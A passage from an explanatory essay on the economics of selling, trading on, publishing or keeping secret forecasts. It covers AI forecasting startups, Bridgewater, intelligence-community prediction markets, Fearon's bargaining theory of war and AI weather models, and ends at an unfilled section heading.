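With the same numbers as before, this comes to $3,553.

| What the owner sells | Buyers' combined profit | Share of the true value's variance that the price reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The precise forecast to one buyer | $5,000 | 50% |
| The precise forecast to 99 buyers | $995 | 99% |
| The same vague forecast to 99 buyers | $141 | 2% |
| A different vague forecast to each of 99 buyers | $3,553 | 50% |

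Selling the precise forecast to everyone is best for the public, but it earns the owner less than a fifth of what one exclusive buyer would pay. If the owner instead sells each buyer a personalised, vague forecast, the market price is no more informative than if one trader had kept the precise forecast secret.

One exclusive buyer is the most profitable option in the table because the model assumes that traders don't mind risk. García and Sangiorgi (2011), in *Information Sales and Strategic Trading*, assume that traders are averse to risk and find that the seller always does best by selling either very imprecise information to as many people as possible or information as precise as possible to a few. An earlier version of the paper shows that selling imprecise information widely is more profitable when there is a lot of noise trading relative to the risk that traders will accept.

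If the noise traders in Kyle's example trade ten times as much, a cautious buyer who won't hold more than 1,000 shares can earn at most about $8,000, however good her forecast is. Ninety-nine buyers with different vague forecasts would typically trade about 1,000 shares each and earn about $35,500 in total. So an exclusive contract suits a small market or a very large fund, and newsletters suit a market that's too big for any one customer.

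No forecasting startup is known to add noise to its forecasts on purpose, and doing so would hurt its tournament scores. But AI services may add noise by accident. Alur and colleagues found that separate runs of one system on the same question can differ a lot, so two customers who each pay for one run will get somewhat different forecasts. Sellers also offer cheaper, less thorough versions. FutureTools' *FutureSearch* (2026), an entry in a directory of AI products, lists prices from $0.15 to $2 per question, depending on the level of effort.

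All this assumes that the customers compete. In *Information Sale and Competition*, Bimpikis, Crapis and Tahbaz-Salehi show that the seller's best strategy depends on how they compete. When each customer wants to do more of what the others do, as when shops raise prices because their rivals have, the seller earns the most by offering the most accurate information to everyone. When customers reduce each other's gains by acting on the same information, as traders do, the seller has a reason to restrict supply or lower the quality. Hospitals planning for an outbreak lose nothing when other hospitals read the same forecast, so an owner can sell precise forecasts widely to buyers like these, who are also the most likely to do something useful with them.

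#### Selling a fund instead of a forecast

An owner can also avoid Arrow's paradox by selling shares in a portfolio built from the forecast, without showing anyone the forecast itself. In a 1990 paper, Admati and Pfleiderer compared this with selling information directly. As Bergemann and Ottaviani summarise the results, the portfolio earns the owner more when one buyer's use of the information greatly reduces its value to the others. It always earns more if the owner can charge an entry fee plus a price per share. Hedge fund fees are loosely similar. Direct sale can be better if buyers already have different information of their own, because each can buy only what she lacks.

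The owner can sell forecasts and also trade on them. *Selling and Trading on Information in Financial Markets* (Admati and Pfleiderer, 1988) examines this combination. The best mix depends on how much the seller and the buyers dislike risk. Subscriptions bring in money even when a forecast turns out to be wrong, so they suit an owner who can't afford large losses.

Selling information also brings it into prices faster than trading on it alone. In *Information Sales and Insider Trading with Long-lived Information*, Cespa compares an analyst who sells information over time to a car maker whose old cars compete with its new ones. Her customers pay less today because of what they learned yesterday, so she gradually loses control of the information. An insider who trades alone doesn't have this problem and releases it more slowly. In Cespa's model, prices are more informative in the analyst's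 market, and orders move prices less.

### Trading first and publishing afterwards

Hirshleifer's speculator bought her claims before she announced the harvest, because the announcement raised their price. The same plan works on a prediction market. The trader from the order-book example spends $5,450 on 10,000 contracts that have a 60% chance of paying $1. If she holds them until the outcome, she has a 60% chance of making $4,550 and a 40% chance of losing $5,450, for an average gain of $550. If she publishes her forecast and other traders believe it, the price rises to about 60 cents and she can sell everything for up to $6,000. She makes about $550 without betting on the outcome, and gets her money back in days.

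Activist short sellers have for years bet against companies and then published their evidence. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Borrowing the shares costs money, and the price may rise before it falls. Ljungqvist and Qian (2016), in *How Constraining Are Limits to Arbitrage?*, studied 124 such campaigns by small investors in the United States between 2006 and 2011. The investors published because they wanted existing shareholders, who don't have to borrow shares, to sell. Many did, and the companies' combined market value fell by at least $14 billion.

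Publishing can determine whether such a bet makes money. Suppose an investor has borrowed $1 million of shares at a fee of 20% a year and expects the price to fall by 10%. If the fall takes six months, the fee uses up the whole $100,000 gain. If she publishes a report that makes the price fall within a week, the fee is about $4,000.

Ljungqvist and Qian also found a jump in the number of people reading the companies' official filings, so investors seem to have checked the claims. They can't check a bare probability this way, so an AI company that wanted to move a price would need either a strong record or published reasoning that people could verify. Systems like FutureSearch's already produce pages of reasoning with hundreds of sources.

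A weaker forecaster may have a different reason to share. In *Information Sharing in Financial Markets*, Goldstein, Xiong and Yang (2021) model two investors, one much better informed than the other. The less informed investor gains by sharing her information unaltered. The better informed investor then trades against it, which offsets the less informed investor's orders and reduces their effect on the price, so she can buy at a lower price. In this model, the better informed investor loses from the exchange and has no similar reason to share what she knows.

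### Which forecasts come out

These motives create a selection problem, because owners tend to release forecasts that are no longer worth trading on, or never were. FutureSearch described the 24 bets it found among 153 Kalshi markets in February. If an owner instead traded on those 24 and published only the other 129 forecasts, the published ones would score well but mostly repeat the market price, so readers would learn little from them.

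Owners also choose which subjects to publish free forecasts about. FutureSearch publishes some on its website and updates them as news arrives. Most are about AI companies that hadn't gone public when it began forecasting them, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines. Investors and journalists want to read about these companies, but few people can trade their shares. Exceptions include a valuation of SpaceX, which readers can compare with its traded price.

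A reader who sees a published forecast far from the market price should ask why the owner hasn't traded until the gap closed. The owner may doubt the forecast. But an excellent forecast could also go untraded because the owner isn't allowed to trade or because the market is too thin to be worth the trouble, as with the SpaceX launch contract where FutureSearch could have bet only $60. Where no market exists, as for most local health and policy questions, the owner has no trading profit to protect, so free forecasts on these subjects should be less affected by selection.

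Outsiders can't measure how strong the effect is without seeing the forecasts that owners withheld.

### What the forecasting companies sell

FutureSearch sells access most openly. Anyone can sign up and get $20 of free credit, then pay $20 or $99 a month or buy more credit. Alexander's question about colds cost $8, far more than the bulk price, presumably because it involved much more research. FutureSearch also let him try the system free so that he could write about it, and added a feature for causal questions after he sent the company a draft. According to the FutureTools directory, FutureSearch's research customers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

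One of its advertised uses is a screen of 100 Polymarket questions that identified 31 as profitable bets. A company that was sure of all 31 could place the bets itself, but the February exercise suggests that it couldn't have invested much and that it can earn more by charging many people to look for their own bets. Other customers have probably found the same bets.

Preseen sells mainly to institutions. Alexander reported that its system was in closed testing, with a waiting list. According to Agarwal, Preseen answers a question in about fifteen minutes and updates the answer as events develop. He says it is running pilots with some of the world's largest hedge funds, a major asset manager, and a global financial data and media company. Selling this way is closer to an exclusive contract than to a newsletter, though Preseen also posts many forecasts online.

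Agarwal also identifies Theo Summer, one of Preseen's two founders, as the person behind the $35 account that grew so fast on Kalshi. Summer now sells forecasts. One career is weak evidence, but the move is what one would expect when a trader can't profitably bet more money on an edge.

Mantic has relied on tournaments and technical writing to prove itself. An investment fund would pay for products like its forecasts of company results under different scenarios, and would want to know who else had bought them.

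Exchanges have a similar choice, because their prices combine many people's forecasts. Kalshi shows its prices to anyone who visits its website, but *Main Street to Wall Street*, in Risk.net, describes plans by Andy Ross, Kalshi's head of institutional business, to charge professional investors for its data.

### Why Bridgewater published its method

Bridgewater's decision to publish is harder to explain because, as a trading firm, it could have said nothing, as Renaissance does. Bridgewater's *AIA Labs*, a page about the group that built the forecaster, suggests some reasons. It invites researchers to apply for jobs, and people from universities and AI companies often want to keep publishing. Bridgewater also manages other people's money, so it has to persuade clients that its AI works. Published test scores help it do that, as tournament results do for a startup.

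It also published the part it had least to lose by sharing. Much of the method came from earlier academic work, and other teams were finding similar methods. On its own, the system was also less accurate than the market price in its largest test on liquid markets. Alur and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a widely available forecaster could make markets harder to predict.

Bridgewater kept its daily forecasts private, along with the rules for turning them into trades. It also kept private two collections that it built up over fifty years and calls irreplaceable: a database of economic and market data that records what people knew at each date, and written reasoning about how markets behave. The dated records would let the firm test a forecaster on past events without leaking the answers, a problem that took Mantic a lot of work to solve. Bridgewater says its AI systems now manage billions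 of dollars and earn returns beyond those of the market, but a reader of the 2025 paper couldn't reproduce the trades.

Bridgewater has continued to publish research, including work in the summer of 2026 on filtering information for investors, turning questions into database searches, and training models with noisy data. Other researchers can use this work, but it doesn't reveal what Bridgewater expects to happen.

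### Why AI developers sell their models instead of trading

If AI forecasts are good enough to trade on, the companies with the best models might be expected to trade. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, and it spent more than that. Trading can bring in comparable sums. Jane Street took in about $20.5 billion from trading in 2024, and the hedge fund Citadel made $16 billion for its investors in 2022. Renaissance's Medallion fund, with $10 billion earning 66% a year, would make about $6.6 billion before fees. AI developers' sales have grown since 2025, but the best trading firms are much more profitable, so the size of the revenue alone doesn't explain why developers sell access instead of trading.

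AI developers sell access to their models partly because they couldn't expect to earn what Jane Street earns by trading. Much of Jane Street's income comes from standing ready to buy and sell, which takes capital, fast connections and decades of experience, and only some comes from predicting events. A developer that started trading would earn only what its forecasts add to prices that already reflect other firms' work. Its income from selling models has no comparable limit, because a model that writes code is just as useful to the next programmer, while a forecast loses trading value with each person who uses it.

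A developer that traded shares might also lose customers. A fund that asks a chatbot to analyse a possible takeover shows the developer what it may buy, and would have to trust that nobody there was trading on its questions. Banks with trading desks have long had to separate staff who know clients' secrets from staff who trade, and not all clients believe the separation works. A developer that earns billions from business customers has a lot to lose from one scandal over misused client information.

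The law also limits some of the options. American law generally allows a company to trade on forecasts it has made from public information. But trading on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source can be insider trading, which could cover a developer that used customers' documents. A company that manages other people's investments or sells personal investment advice usually has to register as an investment adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that this requirement doesn't cover publishers who give every reader the same impersonal advice. A service that answers each customer's own questions about shares is therefore more likely to have to register than a newsletter. FutureSearch labels its market forecasts as information, not investment advice.

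Despite these obstacles, a developer could use its best model privately for a few months before releasing it. It could trade on the forecasts or use them to plan its own products and spending. Planning is easier to do discreetly, since it leaves no record of trades and needs no licence.

### When everyone's forecaster catches up

Hoarding a forecasting system works only if the owner stays ahead, and Alexander estimates that the specialists' lead over ordinary chatbots is already down to about six months. In Kyle's example, a single rival with an equally good forecast more than halves the owner's profit. If a $20-a-month chatbot can match the forecast, the owner will have far more than one rival.

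The owner's other options also lose value with time, which is a reason to use them early. A startup can charge more for its forecasts while chatbots can't match them. It can also use that time to build a track record and a customer list, both of which may outlast its lead in accuracy. This could be why startups whose founders believe they can beat the market still spend their time on tournaments and pilots.

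The owner of a private forecaster can still profit from its existing positions after general models catch up. If a firm buys contracts on an election two years away and general models reach the same forecast nine months later, other traders will push the price towards that forecast, and the firm can sell at a profit without waiting for the vote. The firm's next forecast will be worth less, but the effect on its existing positions is much like that of publishing after trading.

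Agarwal thinks the specialists can keep their lead. Preseen collects data from satellite images, procurement records, diplomatic flights and international school enrolments, and every question that resolves gives it another example to learn from. He says the system flagged unusual Russian flight activity last December before anyone reported it. He is an investor in the company, but Bridgewater's tests give his view some support, since the forecaster did worse than guessing when it couldn't search for information. Alexander thinks the startups have little to protect them and expects the big AI companies to copy them. They could both be partly right. The methods are easy to copy because general models can already search the public news, but private data on flights or supply chains is harder to copy.

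A startup or hedge fund can't stop OpenAI, Anthropic or Google from selling a better model next year, but each of these developers can withhold its own. A developer that did so to protect its forecasts would give up sales of everything else the model can do, and the forecasts would stay exclusive only until a competitor released a model that was about as good.

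## Do governments and intelligence agencies gain by keeping forecasts secret?

Governments mostly use forecasts for their own decisions, such as whether to evacuate an embassy or whether to offer a rival a deal. They don't need to sell a forecast or trade on it, so secrecy costs them no revenue.

The most familiar reason for secrecy is to protect sources. Publishing a forecast that a general will defect can get an informant killed, and publishing one based on an intercepted call can lead the callers to change phones.

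A government's forecasts can also reveal its expectations to a rival. If a government sees only a 20% chance that its parliament will keep funding a war next year, an enemy who learns this will wait instead of negotiating. Hiding the forecast helps the government at the enemy's expense, much as Hirshleifer's trader gained from her neighbours by hiding the harvest forecast.

Officials also fear blame. A 20% forecast of a coup looks like a mistake when the coup happens, even though one in five coups given that forecast should happen. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports interviews with 25 national security professionals, one of whom thought mid-level officials feared that numerical forecasts would leave a record of their errors. Secrecy for this reason protects officials more than it protects the country. Vague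 wording protects them too, since nobody can score a phrase like "it is likely that". But it can also make forecasts less accurate. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) found that finer scales for expressing uncertainty were one of the things that improved the accuracy of geopolitical forecasts.

Finally, publishing a forecast can change the event, as when an enemy reads that one town is a likely target and attacks another.

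### Secret forecasts and secret evidence

An agency can keep a forecast secret even if all the evidence behind it is public. The US Army did this in Afghanistan with Raven Sentry, an AI system that predicted insurgent attacks from news reports, social media, commercial satellite images and records of past attacks. Thomas Spahr, an Army colonel, wrote in the journal *Parameters* in 2024 that by late 2020 it was right about 70% of the time, about as accurate as human analysts but much faster. The Army had no informants to protect, but it still had to hide the forecasts because insurgents could have avoided the places where Raven Sentry predicted attacks.

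An agency can also publish a forecast and withhold the evidence, but the forecast itself reveals something about that evidence. Suppose public forecasters put the chance of a missile test at 30% and an agency announces 85%, which raises the odds 13-fold, from 0.43 to 5.67. If the agency started from the public forecast, it must have evidence that is 13 times as likely to turn up when a test is coming as when it isn't, and the other side will start looking for the leak. An announcement of 35% would reveal almost nothing about the evidence, but it would also add almost nothing to what the public knew. Good public AI forecasts make the inference easier because they give the other side a more reliable starting point.

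### How much did classified evidence help?

The best test of what secrets add to a forecast comes from two projects that the US intelligence community paid for at about the same time. In one, a public tournament held from 2011 to 2015, its research agency, IARPA, had five university and industry teams forecast world events. According to *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), the intelligence community chose more than 200 questions, on topics ranging from oil prices to clashes between China and Japan. The Good Judgment Project, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers who worked from open sources, and it won the tournament. Its best methods were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of their daily forecasts.

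The other project was a prediction market on the intelligence community's classified network, where employees traded points instead of money. It opened in 2010 and, according to Samotin and colleagues, collected about 190,000 forecasts from 4,300 people.

In 2015 Seth Goldstein, who managed the tournament at IARPA, and three co-authors compared Good Judgment with the classified market on 139 questions that both had answered between autumn 2013 and early summer 2014. Good Judgment's most accurate method polled its forecasters, gave more weight to those with good records, and then pushed the combined forecast away from 50%, as Bridgewater's system does. It was 34.7% more accurate than the classified market.

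Newspapers and, for a time, Good Judgment's own website claimed that superforecasters had beaten intelligence analysts by about 30%. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work at Good Judgment, have since corrected this. The claim was based on a poll that combined superforecasters with ordinary volunteers, and nobody has data comparing individual superforecasters with individual analysts.

The study's other comparisons are more relevant to the value of secrets. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out that Good Judgment also ran its own prediction market, which is a closer match for the classified market.

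| How Good Judgment combined its volunteers' forecasts | Accuracy compared with the classified market |
|---|---|
| Weighted poll, pushed away from 50% | 34.7% better |
| Prediction market | About the same |
| Simple average | Notably worse |

When the methods were similar, people who could read secret reports did about as well as volunteers who couldn't. Most of the 34.7% gap probably came from how Good Judgment combined the forecasts, and the agencies might have closed much of it by polling their own staff in the same way.

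The secrets may still have been useful despite this result. The classified market had few traders, which makes a market less accurate, and secret information may have made up for that. The traders may also have been forecasting outside their fields, or they may have trusted secret material too much, since experiments show that people give information more weight when they know it is secret. A clean test would ask one group of people the same questions and give a random half of the group classified access, but no agency has published such a test.

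Goldstein and his co-authors also picked Good Judgment's best method after comparing about twenty, which favours the winner, although several others came within 2% of it. The scoring may have helped the poll too, because the tournament averaged a question's Brier scores over every day it stayed open. For example, a ten-day question might ask about an event that has a 50% chance of happening on the first day and can't happen later. If the event happens, the question closes and the first day's forecast is the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast counts for only a tenth of the score. A forecaster who believes the chance is 50% therefore gets the best expected score by answering 91% on the first day. The tournament rewarded the poll's forecasters under this rule but traders in both markets under a different one.

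The study's most serious limit is its choice of questions. IARPA needed questions it could publish and later settle from public information, and secrets should help least on these. The study doesn't show how well volunteers would have predicted the discovery of a hidden uranium plant. Good Judgment's chief executive, Warren Hatch, acknowledges in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* that his firm's forecasts don't add much when leaders base a decision on classified data.

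*Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) compared the US intelligence community's classified prediction market with ordinary intelligence reports. The reports rarely gave numbers, so five analysts who hadn't worked on them made their own forecasts, read the reports, and then estimated the probabilities that the reports implied. The market was significantly more accurate than these estimates. But *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) objected that each analyst's estimates were largely as accurate as that analyst's own forecasts had been. The analysts' average Brier scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so the study may have measured their forecasting skill as much as the accuracy of the reports.

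Reading the reports didn't make the five analysts more accurate on average. But when a report led an analyst to move a forecast away from the report's conclusion, the move was usually right. The facts in the reports may therefore have been more useful than the judgments.

### Forecasting platforms inside and outside government

The US government had tried to build a public forecasting market a decade earlier. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, funded the Policy Analysis Market, where people would have bet on political and military instability and on how American policy would affect it. The economist Robin Hanson helped design the market and keeps *The Policy Analysis Market (and FutureMAP) Archive*. According to the archive, the team ran laboratory experiments from the start to test whether traders could manipulate prices. The team had planned to cover the whole world but settled for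 the Middle East because the Economist Intelligence Unit charged so much to judge the outcomes.

The market's website invited people to suggest further topics and, according to Science News, listed terrorist attacks and assassinations as possibilities. Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, denounced the project on 28 July 2003, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Headlines in *Press Coverage of the Policy Analysis Market* called it a "terror futures market". John Poindexter, the head of the office that ran it, left the Pentagon within weeks. The market never opened, so nobody learned whether its prices would have been accurate or would have helped an enemy.

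The classified market that IARPA built later lasted ten years but had almost no influence. One person Samotin and colleagues interviewed estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited it. The National Intelligence Council took it over for a while, then handed it back to IARPA, which decided that running a permanent service wasn't its job. The market's funding ran out in 2020.

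The main problems were bureaucracy and lack of interest, not secrecy. Sixty percent of the interviewees blamed bureaucracy, such as the lack of any office responsible for the market, 56% said decision-makers weren't interested in probabilities, and 48% said people didn't know how accurate the forecasts were. One former analyst said of the platform, "I truly did not know it was valuable at all." The researchers recruited most interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, so the percentages aren't representative of the intelligence community, but even people who knew the market well didn't use it. Of the 18 who gave an opinion on a future platform, nine wanted it unclassified, six wanted both kinds, and three wanted it classified.

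Britain took a middle course in April 2020, when its government launched Cosmic Bazaar, an internal forecasting site for officials. *The Economist* reported a year later that 1,300 people from 41 government departments and several allied countries had used it, and that they had to rely on publicly available information. The forecasts are private, but using public evidence lets officials from many departments and countries take part without security problems. The policy centre Perry World House (2022) discussed Cosmic Bazaar as a possible model for the United States. The British government hasn't published a full scored record, so outsiders can't tell whether Cosmic Bazaar forecasts better than a public site.

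The American attempt at an open platform began in 2020 as Foretell, at Georgetown University. It later moved to the University of Maryland as INFER, whose intended users included the intelligence community and the Defense and State Departments. RAND Forecasting Initiative (2024) announced its move to the RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In May 2025, RAND (2025) said it wanted the platform to become the world's leading crowdsourced forecasting enterprise on policy questions. The platform has since closed, and RAND keeps an archive of 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people, and 298 scored questions.

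The record of these platforms suggests that governments benefit little from forecasts, secret or public, unless someone senior asks for them. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* (Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro, 2026) presents forecasting as an addition to analysts' existing methods rather than a replacement, an approach that may meet less resistance.

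### What governments do with AI forecasts

AI removes one of the platforms' difficulties, because it can answer a question in minutes without recruiting a crowd, and can give its reasons. It also reduces what a government gains by hiding a forecast made from public information, because a rival can buy a similar one from a startup for a few dollars. The government's remaining advantages are its classified evidence, any lead its forecasting system has, and its rival's uncertainty about which forecasts it believes.

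Very little is public about how agencies use AI to forecast. *The New York Times* reported in January 2025 that the CIA had built a chatbot that imitates foreign leaders so that analysts can test how they might react. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced Thunderforge, a project led by Scale AI that uses AI agents for military planning and war games, starting with the American commands for the Pacific and Europe. Both projects involve prediction, but neither has produced scored probabilities that outsiders can check. The Pentagon also signed contracts in 2025 with several leading AI developers, including Google and xAI, whose forecasting systems later came close to the superforecasters on ForecastBench.

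Agencies can also run AI models on secret material. In 2024 Microsoft said it had set up a version of GPT-4, cut off from the internet, for American intelligence agencies. A model with access to intercepts and satellite images could forecast better than anything on a public leaderboard, or it could give too much weight to secret reports, as human analysts seem to. An agency could find out by running the same model with and without the secret material and scoring both, a test that was never run on human forecasters. The test would cost little and show the agency which of its expensive sources improve its forecasts.

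### When governments publish what they know

The clearest recent case of a government publishing its forecasts came before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. From late 2021, American officials briefed allies privately and told reporters that Russia was preparing an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. On 3 February they said Russia planned to film a fake attack as a pretext for war. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded six days later.

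A forecast released without its evidence mostly persuades people who already trust the forecaster. The Americans released their conclusions but withheld most of the evidence. When a reporter asked the State Department for proof of the fake-attack plan, its spokesman replied that his statement was the declassified information. Many people remembered the false claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003 and doubted him. France and Germany had also received American warnings in private, but the head of the French armed forces said afterwards that his own services had thought Russia would lose too much by invading.

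The public warnings didn't stop Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They probably made Russian pretexts less believable and helped Western governments agree on sanctions within days, although nobody can know how quickly they would have acted otherwise. Publishing the forecast could save Ukrainian lives, but it could also drive away the investors who were keeping the state solvent. In August 2022 President Zelensky told *The Washington Post* that if he had warned Ukrainians earlier, the economy would have lost $7 billion a month. Others have accused him of leaving people unprepared.

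Governments can also share a secret with a smaller audience. A state often has intelligence that another is breaking international rules and wants others to act on it, but revealing the intelligence would expose how the state got it. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call this the disclosure dilemma. In their 2020 book *Secrets in Global Governance*, they argue that states share more intelligence when an international organisation can receive secrets and protect them.

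Carnegie and Carson's main example is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. After inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme, the agency began in the early 1990s to accept intelligence from its members and to protect it more carefully. At a closed meeting in February 1993, American officials showed the agency's board satellite photographs of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea. Carnegie and Carson find similar patterns in war crimes trials and in disputes over trade and investment. This arrangement favours countries with the best intelligence services, because they choose what to reveal, and the public has to take the result on trust.

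Sharing a forecast made from public information is less of a dilemma because it exposes no source. A state that keeps such a forecast secret must have another reason, such as an advantage in bargaining.

### Could a shared forecast prevent a war?

James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives the standard account of why that advantage matters. War is destructive, so there is usually a settlement both sides would prefer to fighting, and the puzzle is why they don't reach it.

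Suppose countries A and B dispute territory worth $100 billion. A would have a 60% chance of winning a war, and fighting would cost A $15 billion and B $10 billion. A can expect 60 − 15 = $45 billion from war, so it should accept any settlement that gives it more than that. B can expect 40 − 10 = $30 billion, so it should accept any settlement that leaves A with less than $70 billion. Any division that gives A between $45 billion and $70 billion is therefore better for both than war. That range is $25 billion wide, which equals the total cost of fighting.

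Suppose the two sides disagree about who would win. A thinks its chance is 80% and demands at least $65 billion. B thinks A's chance is 40% and will concede at most $50 billion. No settlement satisfies both, so they fight. This happens whenever A's estimate of its chance exceeds B's estimate of A's chance by more than the total cost of war as a share of the prize, which here is 25 percentage points. If both believed a forecast of 60%, they would again both accept any settlement from $45 billion to $70 billion.

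If some wars start because a government overestimates its chances and refuses a reasonable offer, better AI forecasting could prevent some of them even if neither side publishes its forecasts. Two governments that run equally good AI systems on the same public information should reach similar estimates. If only one has such a system, the other can still overestimate its chances, so the better-informed side may have a reason to share its forecast.

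Fearon argues that states don't simply tell each other what they know because they have reasons to lie. Suppose B has hidden defences that cut A's real chance of winning a war from 60% to 40%. A doesn't know this and demands $65 billion, but B won't concede more than $50 billion. B could describe its defences, but A has little reason to believe it, because B would say the same thing without them to get a better deal. B could prove its claim by showing A the defences, but A could then plan around them. Fearon's historical example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Most Russian leaders expected an easy victory, while Japan's military planners thought the odds were about even, and Japan couldn't explain its confidence without giving away its plans.

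In this example, an AI forecaster working from public information would give 60%, and A would become more confident in the wrong number. An article for Australia's Lowy Institute points out that countries also often deliberately make war look more or less likely than it is, which distorts the probabilities of public forecasters who take their actions at face value. In principle, a neutral body could inspect both sides' secrets and publish only a probability. But if it published 40% when public forecasters said 60%, A would know that B was hiding something important.

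The forecast also has to be right. Before the 2022 invasion American officials reportedly told Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours, and Russia's plans seem to have assumed a quick victory too. The two governments roughly agreed about the outcome, and both were wrong. A shared forecast of a long and costly war might have discouraged Putin. But even a correct forecast of who would win doesn't show how many deaths each side will accept, which each government knows better than any outsider does.

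Information can't remove the cause of some wars, because Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states can't commit to keeping their promises. If everyone agrees that A's chance of winning will fall from 60% today to 30% in ten years, B will be able to insist at that point that A keep no more than $40 billion, because B would get $60 billion by fighting. A can expect $45 billion from a war now. If most of the territory's value lies more than ten years ahead, A does better to attack while it is strong, unless B can credibly promise not to use its future advantage. Publishing an accurate forecast of the shift in power would give A an earlier and more certain reason to attack.

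## What does weather forecasting show about public and private prediction?

Weather is the longest-running case of prediction that governments give away and companies sell. In 1859 a storm off Wales wrecked the ship *Royal Charter* and killed about 450 people. In response, Robert FitzRoy, who ran the office that became Britain's Met Office, set up storm warnings for ports, and in 1861 he began publishing daily forecasts in *The Times*. Companies have sold forecasts to airlines, shippers and farmers for decades, and hedge funds now employ their own meteorologists.

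### Why governments share their observations

A three-day forecast for Paris depends on today's weather over the Atlantic, and a two-week forecast depends on the whole atmosphere, which no country can measure alone. A country that runs 1% of the world's weather stations shares 1% of the readings and gets the other 99%, so sharing makes sense even for a government that cares only about its own citizens.

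Governments organise the exchange of weather data through the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency with 193 member states and territories. WMO (2021) called free and unrestricted exchange its bedrock since its founding more than 70 years earlier. Under the policy approved in October 2021, members "shall" exchange a core set of data, according to the Global Ocean Observing System (GOOS), and have a weaker obligation to exchange a second tier. The two tiers go back to a compromise in 1995, when several European weather services were selling data and didn't want foreign companies to get it free and compete with them. WMO can't punish a member that withholds data, so the system depends on each country needing data from the others.

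The exchange of weather data breaks down in war. Both sides in the Second World War encrypted their weather reports, and in June 1944 German forecasters had few observations from the Atlantic. German commanders didn't expect a landing in that week's bad weather, but Allied forecasters had predicted a short break in it.

National weather services also publish their finished forecasts for free, although they could charge for them. Taxpayers have already paid for the satellites and computers, and serving another reader costs almost nothing. Storm warnings also work badly as a private product, because people without a subscription need to evacuate too.

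### What AI changed

Conventional forecasts come from supercomputers that simulate the physics of the atmosphere, while AI models learn from past weather. Developers train them mostly on ERA5, a free reconstruction of the world's past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which 23 member states fund. A typical model is trained to predict the atmosphere's state six hours ahead from its current state. To forecast further ahead, it uses its own prediction as the next starting point, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps.

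In 2023 Google DeepMind published research in which its GraphCast model beat ECMWF's conventional two-week forecast. ECMWF then rewrote its strategy around AI, according to Insurance Journal's *AI Drives Weather Data Demand Surge for Europe's Top Forecaster* (2025). ECMWF launched its own AI model, AIFS, early in 2025, and in July added a version that runs 50 simulations. If 15 show rain, the forecast is roughly a 30% chance of rain. AIFS can produce a raw forecast in three minutes, compared with thirty for the conventional system, according to Energy Connects' *A New AI Weather Model Is Already Changing How Energy Is Traded*.

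Google and ECMWF released their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Other developers keep their models private and sell the forecasts. Pelmorex trained a model on 40 years of ERA5 weather data and sells its forecasts to energy traders through a data feed called *Gaia Energy*. The satellite company Spire also sells AI forecasts to energy traders.

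| Model | Developer | What outsiders can get |
|---|---|---|
| GraphCast, GenCast, NeuralGCM | Google | Code and weights |
| AIFS | ECMWF | Code, weights and daily forecasts |
| FuXi | Researchers in China | Code and weights |
| FuXi-S2S | Researchers in China | Past forecasts for 2002–2021 |
| Gaia | Pelmorex | A paid data feed |
| AI-S2S | Spire | Paid forecasts |

ECMWF used to charge for most of its data. Licensees in insurance, farming, the media and other industries paid about €36,000 a year on average, and the licence terms stopped some of them from passing forecasts on. Shipping companies, for example, couldn't send them to their own fleets. On 1 October 2025, ECMWF put its entire catalogue of real-time forecasts under a licence that lets anyone reuse them, including commercially, if they credit the source (ECMWF, 2025). The data is now free, but ECMWF can still charge for delivering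 large volumes of it. Anyone can download a subset at 25 km resolution for free, and ECMWF planned to add its 9 km forecasts during 2026, with a two-hour delay. Under the new licence, a private service, Open-Meteo, began redistributing the 9 km forecasts with no added delay, which made ECMWF's delay less important.

#### How accurate the models are

AI models now often beat physical models on the standard measures, but the ranking depends on what a user needs to know. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested how well six AI models and ECMWF's physical model predicted when continuous monsoon rain would start in a particular region, which matters to Indian farmers. For 2019 to 2024, most models' forecasts up to 15 days ahead were about two days closer to the true date than the historical average. At 16 to 30 days,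 most did no better than that average, though a few kept some skill for about three weeks. No model was best on every measure and in every region.

All the models that gave probabilities were overconfident, whereas language models are usually underconfident. A statistical correction like Bridgewater's can reduce either problem.

The models had trained on most years since 1979, and each year adds only one new monsoon to test them on, so Masiwal and colleagues also ran the open models on 1965 to 1978, which were outside all of the models' training data. They couldn't do this with FuXi-S2S because its weights aren't public. FuXi-S2S did well over a period that overlapped with its training data, but its probabilities did worse than the historical average in the only three years that offered a fair test. Three years are too few to show that the model is bad, and outsiders can't settle the question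 unless its developers release the model.

Spire claims on its *Energy trading* page that its model beat ECMWF's on temperature and on a measure of air pressure over six weeks in early 2026. Spire ran this test itself, using ECMWF's open forecasts for comparison. Anyone can check ECMWF's forecasts this way, but only people who pay can see Spire's.

### What better public forecasts are worth

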